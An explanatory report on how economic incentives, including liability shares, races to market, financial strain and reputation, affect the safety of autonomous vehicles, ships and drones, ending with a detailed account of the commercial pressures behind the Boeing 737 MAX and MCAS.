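# How economic incentives shape the safety of autonomous cars, ships and aircraft

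## Where safety decisions are made and who pays for them

An autonomous system is a machine whose software senses its surroundings and controls its movement for some period without a person's commands. Driverless taxis carry passengers, small uncrewed vessels survey the seabed, and drones deliver parcels. The companies that build and run these machines choose how many sensors to fit, how cautiously the software acts, how long to test and when to open for business. Those choices take money or time, and they affect how often people get hurt. The company that makes a choice does not always pay when it goes wrong.

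Specialists disagree about what counts as "autonomous". IWASS (2019), a workshop of safety researchers in Trondheim, reserved the word for systems that make independent decisions and adapt to new circumstances, and used "automation" for machines that reproduce an action without choosing it. Much of an airliner's software is automation by that definition. The National Engineering Policy Centre, in *The journey to an autonomous transport system* (2020), classed the fly-by-wire software that turns a pilot's inputs into movements of the aircraft as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. A wider definition that includes automation is more useful for studying economic incentives, because a manufacturer that leaves out a second sensor saves the same amount whether the software makes independent decisions or follows a fixed rule.

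For cars, the important distinction is between driver assistance and automated driving systems. Driver assistance steers and brakes, for example to keep a car centred in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the standard scale of driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. Its *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) counts people using driver support features as driving even with their feet off the pedals. They must supervise constantly, according to the body's magazine, SAE Update (2022), and at Level 2 they must be ready to take over "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task within set conditions and, once deployed, needs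 no supervising driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) puts such systems at Levels 3 to 5, though at Level 3 a person must still take the wheel on request. A local driverless taxi, which may have no steering wheel, is a Level 4 system.

At sea, the corresponding term is maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), which means a ship that can operate to some degree without human control. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for such cargo ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the code has applied voluntarily since July 2026, and IMO expects a binding version to take effect in 2032. The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*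 (2026), covers remote control as well as autonomy, but extra automation alone does not bring a conventional ship under the code. An autopilot that holds a course while an officer keeps watch is therefore closer to driver assistance. The electric vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, is a clear example of a MASS. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, writes from experience at the survey company Ocean Infinity that even ships with no one aboard have people attending to them. The company's operators monitor several vessels from shore and step in when needed.

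Aviation also has both kinds. Airline pilots supervise an autopilot much as a driver supervises lane centring, while a delivery drone flying beyond its operator's sight is more like a driverless taxi.

### From concept to service

Economic incentives first affect safety when a company sets the requirements for what the machine must do, where, and how safely. A system's operating conditions are the roads, waters, airspace, weather and speeds that engineers design it for. A robotaxi that keeps to mapped streets in good weather is easier to make safe than one that goes everywhere, but it earns fares on fewer trips. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that safety engineers could traditionally rely on a driver or pilot to keep the vehicle within its operating conditions. Without that person, the machine has to recognise when it is leaving those conditions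 and respond safely, and engineering it to do so costs money.

The level of safety required also leaves room for choice. In ISO 26262, the international standard for vehicle electronics, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, the developer prepares a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman and Widen observe that the people who write the safety case also define what "safe" means in it. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise have mainly promoted a comparison with human drivers. The IMO's benchmark is the safety expected of a conventional ship. Neither comparison determines exactly how much a company must spend on safety.

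Safety also depends on redundant hardware, which provides a second, independent way of sensing or acting if the first fails. Each extra sensor adds to the cost of every vehicle in the fleet, and adding one after production starts is expensive. Sometimes a regulator decides who buys the equipment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, with exceptions near airports, in busier controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). That would shift part of the cost of avoiding collisions from drone companies to private pilots, who would have to buy a transmitter or accept the duty to yield. The FAA reopened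 public comment on this provision in January 2026, and on 3 December the final rule was still under review, four days before its legal deadline.

Engineers then tune the software, which can err by raising a false alarm, where it reacts to a danger that is not there, or by missing a real hazard. Software that brakes more readily misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms, and customers notice every needless stop. Some risky behaviour is programmed in. Koopman and Widen cite a driving automation system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, in breach of traffic law. The practice ended only with a recall, a formal correction of a safety defect in vehicles already in use, which may consist only of a software update.

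Developers pay for testing before the product earns any money. The National Engineering Policy Centre warned that tests of separate components do not represent the behaviour of the whole system, so developers need trials of the complete machine as well as the cheaper component tests. The IMO's code gives shipowners some relief by allowing a flag state, the country where a ship is registered, to issue a provisional certificate. This lets the ship start operating during its trials, for a fixed period and area and with extra safeguards.

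Safety approval costs money, and duplicating it can add to the cost with little benefit. According to the Centre, the UK Ministry of Defence reportedly tested the Airbus Zephyr drone in Australia because permission was hard to get at home. British authorities did not recognise the results, and clearing the drone again doubled the cost and effort. The FAA's proposal for drones flown beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) would instead reduce the approval burden. Manufacturers would show compliance through industry standards accepted by the FAA rather than traditional certification, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Operators would need either a certificate or a permit, which involves a lighter review. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* lists package delivery among the lower-risk uses that could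 qualify for a permit.

An operator waiting for final approval of an autonomous ship can have to pay for both the automation and the crew it is meant to replace. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that the ship Marit was still sailing with two people aboard in July 2026, pending final approval. The double cost gives the operator a reason to want approval quickly, though nothing suggests that anyone has taken shortcuts to get it.

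Much of the saving comes from staffing. Krogness reports that Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed survey vessel, needs 75% less crew than the larger ships it replaces, and developers now want one team ashore to watch several ships. If several get into difficulty at once, the plan is to hand some of them to another team, which works only if the company keeps another team on duty. The IMO's code addresses the risk that companies will stretch a crew over too many ships. If a flag state has approved a remote centre for one ship, adding another may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval.

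Updates continue for as long as the machine is in service, and the time and checking they require differ widely between industries. The Centre reported in 2020 that changing the software of a British autonomous test car and loading it across the fleet took six hours. Rail suppliers needed eight weeks to write a change and 17 more to establish that it was safe. At sea, a software update that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can trigger a new survey of the ship. Fast updates help when a defect needs fixing, but they also make it cheaper to launch first and repair later.

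### Who decides and who pays

The organisation that makes safety decisions is often not the one that pays for an accident. The usual arrangements are as follows, under US rules for everything except the ship.

| System | Develops | Buys | Operates | Approves | Bears accident costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Technology company; a carmaker often supplies the vehicle | Developer or fleet partner | Developer or fleet partner, with remote staff | Manufacturer certifies its own compliance with federal vehicle standards; some states issue permits | Operator, developer and their insurers |
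| Car with driver assistance | Carmaker and suppliers | Motorist or fleet owner | Driver | Manufacturer certifies its own compliance | Driver and driver's insurer first; carmaker if a claimant proves a defect |
| Autonomous ship | Shipyard and technology suppliers | Shipowner | Shipping company, with crew aboard or ashore | Flag state, or a classification society acting for it | Shipowner and its insurers; suppliers in some cases |
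| Airliner's flight-control software | Aircraft maker and suppliers | Airline or leasing company, as part of the aircraft | Airline and its pilots | FAA, with some checks delegated to the maker's employees | Airline, aircraft maker and their insurers |
| Delivery drone | Drone company | Often the same company | Delivery company | FAA | Operator and its insurers; manufacturer if a claimant proves a defect |

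In every row, victims also bear any losses they cannot recover. A classification society is a private body that sets technical rules for ships and inspects them, usually at the shipowner's or shipyard's expense. Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's own employees check compliance on the regulator's behalf.

A company that develops, owns and runs its robotaxis pays for many of its own crashes, which gives it a reason to prevent them. When a carmaker sells driver assistance, however, the driver usually pays first. Under the IMO's code, a ship's master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when working from an office ashore. For drones, Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes a proposed shift of responsibility towards the operator, which is more often a company than an individual. Few companies have reached that stage. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy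 Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with certificates under Part 135, the rules for small air carriers.

Some harms fall on people outside the transaction, and no company in the table pays for them. Economists call these harms externalities. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, according to Koopman and Widen. Often a car had stopped where it was because its software could not handle the situation safely. Nobody definitively showed that the interference injured anyone, but firefighters lost time and attention, and people waiting for help faced added risk. A company that counts only its own crashes would miss these problems.

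### What it takes to show that money reduced safety

Linking an accident to a decision to save money requires evidence that the financial incentive existed, that it affected the decision, and that the decision contributed to harm or risk. Contracts, prices, bonus schemes and launch schedules can establish the incentive. Its effect on the decision is harder to show, and usually takes internal messages, minutes, testimony, or a design that changed after someone calculated its cost. Investigators use vehicle logs, wreckage, simulations and tests to assess whether the decision contributed to harm.

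Many accident reports establish only that a decision contributed to harm. This is partly because international rules say the sole purpose of investigating an aircraft accident is to prevent future ones, not to assign blame, and investigators can often explain a crash without examining the company's accounts. In the unusual case of the Boeing 737 MAX, investigators obtained commercial documents and internal messages as well as flight data.

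An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a commercial incentive shaped a vehicle's behaviour. Another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but hit her. After stopping, the robotaxi pulled over to the side of the road with the woman underneath it. Koopman and Widen rejected the company's portrayal of this as unforeseeable and argued that a vehicle should not move until it has established where the person it has just struck is lying. Pulling over clearly contributed to the harm. Commercial pressure could explain the manoeuvre, since a stationary taxi blocks traffic, earns nothing and irritates the city. But a car stopped in a live lane is also dangerous, so an engineer with no thought of revenue might have programmed the same thing. The sequence of events does not show which consideration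 shaped the software.

The rolling stops raise the same problem more clearly, because the maker undisputedly intended the cars to roll. Only evidence about the decision could show whether the aim was to please customers, match other drivers' habits or keep the cars from being hit from behind. Without that evidence, a commercial motive is an inference whose strength depends on the circumstances. Missing evidence does not clear a company either, because firms seldom record that they chose a part because it was cheaper, and their internal papers tend to become public only when someone sues or a legislature investigates. The same caution applies to a company's claim that commercial interest made its product safer.

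## How much safety a company chooses to buy

Economists can work out when a company should be expected to spend too little on safety, even without seeing its internal papers. They treat safety as something the company buys. Each extra million dollars of sensors, testing or staff makes an accident less likely, and a company that cares only about money stops buying when another million would save it less than a million in accident costs. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser describe the maker of an autonomous car this way, as setting its price and safety investment to minimize the sum of expected production costs and crash losses.

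### The basic model

Suppose a company is preparing to launch a driverless fleet and spends x million dollars on making it safe. With no spending, the probability of a serious accident would be p0. Each million removes the same fraction of the risk that remains, and the number k sets the size of that fraction:

p(x) = p0 × exp(−kx)

An accident would do H million dollars of harm, with injuries and deaths converted into money. The company bears a share s of that harm and other people bear the rest. Its total expected cost is

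x + s × p(x) × H

Another million of safety adds 1 to the first term and takes roughly s × k × p(x) × H off the second. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, which happens at

x = (1/k) × ln(s × k × p0 × H)

If s × k × p0 × H is 1 or less, even the first million costs more than it saves, and the company spends nothing.

As an invented example, let p0 be 0.2, k be 0.1 and H be $500 million. The first $1 million spent on safety lowers the probability of an accident from 20% to 18.1%, which avoids about $9.5 million of expected harm. The 23rd million avoids only about $1 million. A company that bears all the harm (s = 1) therefore stops spending at about $23 million, which leaves a 2% probability of an accident.

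If the company bears only 30% of the harm, it spends about $11 million on safety and the risk is 6.7%. Another $1 million would prevent more than $3 million of harm, but the company doesn't spend it because most of the benefit would go to other people. Compared with spending $23 million, spending $11 million leaves the company about $5 million better off and raises everyone else's expected losses by about $16 million.

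Safety work also delays the first fares. If each dollar spent on safety costs the company another dollar through delay, safety becomes twice as expensive. The company that bears 30% of the harm then spends only about $4 million on safety, and the risk rises to 13.3%.

| Share of harm the company bears | Cost of a dollar of safety, including delay | Safety spending | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
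| 100% | $1 | $23 million | 2% |
| 100% | $2 | $16 million | 4% |
| 30% | $1 | $11 million | 6.7% |
| 30% | $2 | $4 million | 13.3% |
| 10% | $1 | Nothing | 20% |

High spending on safety is poor evidence of a safe product. At the company's preferred level of spending, the remaining risk is 1/(s × k × H), which does not depend on the design's starting risk, p0. A company that starts with a more dangerous design therefore spends more to reach the same remaining risk.

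The model also assumes that managers know the risk they start with. If they underestimate it, they can spend too little on safety even when the company bears all the harm. Suppose such a company believes p0 is 5% when it is really 20%. It spends about $9 million and leaves a true risk of 8%, which is higher than the risk left by a well-informed company that bears only 30% of the harm.

A constant k is also a simplification, because the timing of safety work matters. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate by Frola and Miller for the US Department of Defense that engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in development. If that is right, a dollar spent at the design stage would buy more safety than one spent after the design is fixed.

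### Why companies bear only part of the harm

Externalities reduce the share of the harm that the company bears. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, Lim and Taeihagh (2019) warn of perverse incentives to write driving algorithms that discriminate between groups of road users and promote risky driving. For example, a robotaxi company could gain from software that protects passengers at the expense of pedestrians, because only the passengers choose the company and pay it.

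A company may also be too poor to pay for all the harm it causes. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses its incentives with a model of accidents. Suppose the company in the example would be liable for the full $500 million but has only $150 million in assets and no insurance. Bankruptcy caps its loss at 30% of the harm, so it spends $11 million on safety instead of $23 million. It would still pay in full for a $2 million collision, so it keeps its full incentive to prevent minor accidents but has a much weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

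Limited assets can also lead a company to enter a business it should stay out of. Shavell (2005) showed that people who could cause more harm than they can pay for take up risky activities too often. His model dealt with individuals, though he expected many of its conclusions to hold for firms. A start-up with too few assets to cover the harm it could cause might launch a service whose expected harm is greater than its benefits.

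Buyers could make up for some of this by paying more for safer products, but only if they can tell which products are safer. George Akerlof used second-hand cars in 1970 to explain how hidden quality can harm a market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

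Safety is hard to judge because serious accidents are rare. In the example, a fleet whose owner spent nothing on safety would still have a clean record 80% of the time, compared with 98% for a fleet whose owner spent $23 million. Passengers therefore learn little from a clean record and have little reason to pay the careful company a higher fare, which leaves it with higher costs and the same income.

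### Milestones and races

Employees' incentive to take care depends partly on what managers reward. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a large reward for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. The employer may therefore do better with a weaker reward or a fixed salary. A bonus for opening in a new city by June, for example, rewards an engineering team for meeting the date but not for preventing accidents, because nobody can count the accidents that another month of testing would have prevented. Each extra week of safety work puts the team's bonus at greater risk, even if the company would bear the full cost of a crash. Investors who release money at set milestones can put the same pressure on a whole company.

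Di and colleagues apply ideas from the same branch of economics to the software. They ask how easily a programmer can specify the right behaviour in advance, and how easily anyone can measure the result. Merging into traffic is hard to program but its results are easier to measure, so they favour controlling it by outcomes. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train driving software, does this by giving the software a numerical reward to maximise, though the behaviour it learns may surprise its programmers. A reward that measured journey time precisely but near misses poorly could cause the same problem in the software as the engineers' bonus.

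Competition makes delay more expensive for a company if the first to market takes most of the business. A late launch deprives customers of a useful service for a while, which is a loss to society. Any business that moves to a rival is a loss to the slower company but not to society, because the rival gains it. A company in a race counts both losses, so it hurries more than its customers would want. Hendrycks and colleagues assert that competing corporations often put low development costs and an early launch ahead of the safest product, though the only case they give is the Boeing 737 MAX.

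*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a race to develop artificial intelligence, which also fits patent races and drug development. Two teams compete to complete a number of development steps and win a large prize. In each round, a careful team pays 1 for safety precautions and moves at speed 1, while a team that cuts corners pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, v. The teams also split a small benefit of 4 each round in proportion to their speeds. A team that cuts corners risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

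In the simulations, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps at normal speed. With v at 1.5 and a 60% chance of disaster, each team's average payoff per round is as follows.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team that cuts corners | 61 | 31 |

Two careful teams split the prize, so each gets 50 a round. Each also gets 2 from the small benefit and pays 1 for precautions, for a total of 51. A team that cuts corners against a careful rival wins the whole prize sooner, which is worth 150 a round, and gets 2.4 from the small benefit. It has only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is about 61. The careful rival gets 1.6 from the small benefit and pays 1 for precautions, which leaves it with 0.6. If both teams cut corners, they split the 150 and the small benefit equally, but each faces a 60% risk of disaster, so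 each can expect about 31.

Each team does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both were careful. Han and colleagues found that copying the rival's previous move, which sustains cooperation in many repeated games, does not help here. They then simulated a population of 100 teams that tend to imitate the more successful ones. At a speed v of 1.5, the population drifts towards unsafe development whenever the risk of disaster is below 78%, or 1 − 1/(3v). Careful development gives the teams a higher average payoff once the risk exceeds 33%, or 1 − 1/v. Between 33% and 78%, each team's interest conflicts with the group's.

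In the model, cutting corners is better for all the competing teams when the risk of disaster is below 33%. That conclusion cannot carry over to robotaxis or aircraft, because a disaster in the model destroys the winnings of the team that caused it and harms nobody else. Counting harm to passengers and bystanders would lower the level of risk at which caution is best for society.

Han and colleagues also let careful teams penalise or reward their rivals, though doing so slowed the careful team too. A penalty slows down a team that cuts corners. For example, a company might report misconduct to the authorities or refuse to share technology. A reward speeds up another careful team, for example by lending it staff or knowledge. Where individual and group interests conflicted, penalties usually reduced unsafe development more than rewards did. Penalties could help even when they slowed the punisher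 as much as the offender. Rewards worked better than caution alone only if they sped up the recipient by more than they slowed the giver, and they beat penalties only when they slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient a great deal.

When the risk was low, however, very effective penalties suppressed fast development that was beneficial under the model's assumptions, while rewards did not. The authors therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong penalties for technologies already known to be risky, such as new aircraft models. A new autonomous system can belong to both groups, because the harm from a crash is well understood long before anyone knows how often the software will cause one.

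### Evidence from airlines and product recalls

These models imply that a company short of money should be less safe, because it has less to lose in court and finds it harder to pay for precautions whose benefits come years later. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a percentage of sales) in the previous year. Using the earlier year kept the cost of an accident from distorting the profit figure. She also allowed for the length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan operations, and industry-wide changes over time.

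Rose estimated that an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate was imprecise and just missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This makes a causal link more plausible, because it counts against the idea that some airlines simply have good managers who produce both profits and safety.

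The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines. Rose's estimates imply that the same rise in margin would cut their accidents by roughly 15% to 21%, while she found no clear effect at the largest airlines. Accidents were too rare to confirm this difference, so she also examined less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, but large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. These figures depend on what airlines choose to report, so if struggling airlines hide more of their incidents, the true effect at small airlines is larger than she estimated.

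Rose found no rise in accident risk after the United States deregulated airline competition in 1978, although many people had feared that price competition would make flying more dangerous. Federal safety rules stayed in force, and she suggests that inspectors may have left the largest airlines less freedom to vary their spending on safety.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later analysis by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10% gap between an airline's performance and its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. A shortage of money alone cannot explain this pattern, but it would make sense if managers were most tempted to cut spending when a small saving would let them reach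 their target.

Debt is a common measure of a manufacturer's financial strain. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that US firms with more debt had more frequent and more severe recalls. Bad management might cause both debt and recalls, so they also studied two outside shocks that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They also found that firms with more debt falling due at the start of the financial crisis had more recalls afterward. Both tests strengthen the case that financial strain itself made products less safe.

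An earlier, preliminary version of the research, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013), examined 816 recalls by listed companies between 2006 and 2010. In an average year, a company had a 6.73% chance of a recall. Moving from low debt (the 10th percentile) to high debt (the 90th) raised that chance by 1.28 percentage points, or about a fifth. Recalls were also more common at companies with a wide pay gap between the chief executive and the next layer of managers. The researchers suggest that a bigger reward for promotion encourages managers to take risks.

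The effect of debt varies by country. Yang, Li and Wu (2023), in *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, confirmed that indebted manufacturers in the United States had more product failures, but found that those in China had fewer. They attribute the difference to Chinese creditors having more trouble enforcing debts, so default harms a company less and an indebted company can keep investing.

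Time pressure has affected car manufacturing as well. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* reports that cars built in plants running above 100% of capacity had more than eight additional recalls, which cost the carmakers an extra $167 million. That finding concerns manufacturing faults, and testing software under a tight deadline is a different kind of work.

These percentages do not apply directly to autonomous systems. An airline that cuts back on maintenance or training adds a little risk to many separate flights, while one faulty software update can affect every vehicle in a fleet at once. A developer that has not opened for business has no operating margin to compare with its crash rate. Recalls are also an awkward measure because they count only defects a company has found and acknowledged. A careful company may recall its vehicles often when the remedy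 is a cheap software update. Only 139 of the 816 recalls in the 2013 research involved vehicles, and the rest involved food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods.

### When reputation makes safety profitable

A crash can cost a company far more than the damages it pays. Rose points out that passengers, employees and insurers all have reason to watch an airline's safety, and that a safer airline may be able to charge higher fares and pay less for wages and insurance. A company that earns good profits from returning customers also risks losing those profits after a crash.

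The basic model can include this by adding the future profit that an accident would destroy, R, to the company's share of the harm. Its expected cost becomes x + p(x) × (s × H + R). Suppose the company that bears 30% of the harm makes $50 million a year, and an accident would drive away 70% of that profit for ten years. Ignoring interest, it would lose $350 million of profit on top of $150 million in damages, so it spends $23 million on safety, the same as if it bore all the harm.

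Investors punish companies for safety failures. In the 2013 research, a company's shares fell by an average of 1.72% over the 11 days around a recall announcement, a loss of about $286 million. Kini and colleagues also cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that shareholders lost far more from car and drug recalls than the recall campaigns themselves cost. Sales also fell, and companies responded by advertising more, but the researchers found no consistent increase in research or capital spending. Some of the effort to restore a reputation may therefore do nothing for safety.

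Reputation protects people only if customers hear about failures, blame the right company and can switch to another. The 2013 research found more recalls among companies with large market shares and in industries with few competitors, as one would expect if customers with little choice have trouble punishing a bad product. Large companies also make more things that can go wrong, but the researchers controlled for size. A city's only robotaxi operator might have little fear of losing passengers over poor safety.

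Customers may also blame the whole industry. Recalls slightly reduced competitors' share prices and cut those of important suppliers by 1.23%. A careful company can therefore lose business because of a careless rival, which does not pay for that loss. This gives established companies a reason to support common safety standards, since a good record does not fully protect them.

The company must also expect to be around long enough to benefit. If the company in the example looks only one year ahead, because it may run out of cash or its owners plan to sell, it counts $35 million of lost profit instead of $350 million. It then spends about $13 million on safety and accepts a 5.4% risk of an accident.

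## How a promise to airlines shaped the Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Years earlier, Boeing had told airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. It had also agreed to cut the price of every aircraft it sold to one airline if the airline's pilots needed simulator training after all.

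Much of the public evidence about these decisions comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Over 18 months, the committee's investigators collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report and argue against both Boeing and the FAA, so the company emails and slides they quote are better evidence than their conclusions about motive. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the agency's rules.

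### From Airbus's new engines to Southwest's discount

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing at first leaned towards designing an entirely new aircraft in response. James Albaugh, who ran its airliner division, told employees in January 2011 that he did not think the company would put new engines on the 737. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to say he was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. In July, American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and pledged to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines. Boeing announced the new model, the 737 MAX, in August with commitments for 496 aircraft.

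Updating the 737 was cheaper as well as faster. An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a 737 with new engines about $3 billion. Choosing the cheaper project was an ordinary competitive decision, and an updated design can be safe. But the choice tied Boeing to an airframe from the 1960s. It also gave the company a selling point, because airlines that flew the previous model, the 737 Next Generation (NG), could have the same pilots fly the MAX with little retraining.

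The FAA sorts the training that pilots need to move between related models into five levels, from A to E. Level A requires only reading about the differences, Level B requires a lecture or computer course followed by a test, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted the MAX to require no more than Level B training, lasting 16 hours or less, and Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told committee staff that this was a "design objective". The goal had a safety benefit as well as a commercial one, since similar controls make it less likely that a pilot who flies both models will confuse them. But in 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned colleagues that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because simulators were scarce.

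Boeing's December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX, obliged it to discount each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the NG. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft. A simulator requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, and nearly twice that if Southwest had used all its options. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have taken about 7% to 8% of the profit on each of Southwest's aircraft.

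The discount depended on the FAA's decision about training, regardless of whether pilots needed it. If an engineer had found a good reason for simulator sessions, it would have given the FAA grounds for a decision that would cost Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars. In the basic model, the clause made one safety measure more expensive without changing its benefit.

Boeing announced in July 2014 that NG pilots would not need a simulator course, while the FAA was still questioning that assumption. In August 2016 the agency provisionally approved Level B training, a computer course that it estimated pilots could finish in about two hours. The next month Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their part in the approval. In March 2017 the chief technical pilot wrote that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator. That year he also talked an airline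 out of using one, and in December he told a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". These messages leave little doubt that Boeing staff understood the training goal in terms of money, but they were written too late to have influenced the design.

### Why the MAX had MCAS

When Boeing designed the 737, passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand, so the aircraft sits low. The NG's engines clear the ground by 17 inches, compared with 28 inches on Boeing's 787. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

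This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Adding thrust could pitch the nose up further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a tight test turn that the FAA requires, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although the rules call for a smooth response. Boeing's engineers first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they turned to software.

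When a sensor showed that the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In the original design, MCAS acted only at higher speeds and in manoeuvres that airline passengers would not normally experience, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the previous limit. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing acknowledged that it had not repeated its analysis of single and multiple failures for the new design. Teal, who approved the redesign, told committee staff that he had relied on his engineers' advice and had not known at the time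 that MCAS depended on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched sides from flight to flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could trim it back up, but the false reading remained, so MCAS pushed the nose down again. Such faults were foreseeable, because the sensors stick out from the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites Bloomberg's count of at least 140 damaged sensors on US aircraft since the early 1990s.

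Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version uses at least two sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation and has less power over it. Pilots can stop it by pulling back on the control column. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned the MAX's version to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly.

### Describing MCAS to the FAA and to pilots

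On 4 May 2013 Teal sent senior managers a list of the programme's open risks. One was that an autopilot change required by MCAS might push training beyond the goal of 16 hours of Level B.

Later that month a group of Boeing employees proposed dropping the name MCAS and treating the function as a revision of speed trim, an existing 737 system that also moves the stabilizer automatically. They wrote in a company database that every new "buzzword" was a cost to Boeing and the airlines, because it meant changing manuals and training. According to minutes sent out on 7 June, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company and describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee who checked compliance on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

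The minutes record a commercial reason for the wording, but Boeing disputes that it concealed anything. Its lawyer told the committee in September 2020 that employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, that MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system, and that no senior official attended the 2013 meeting.

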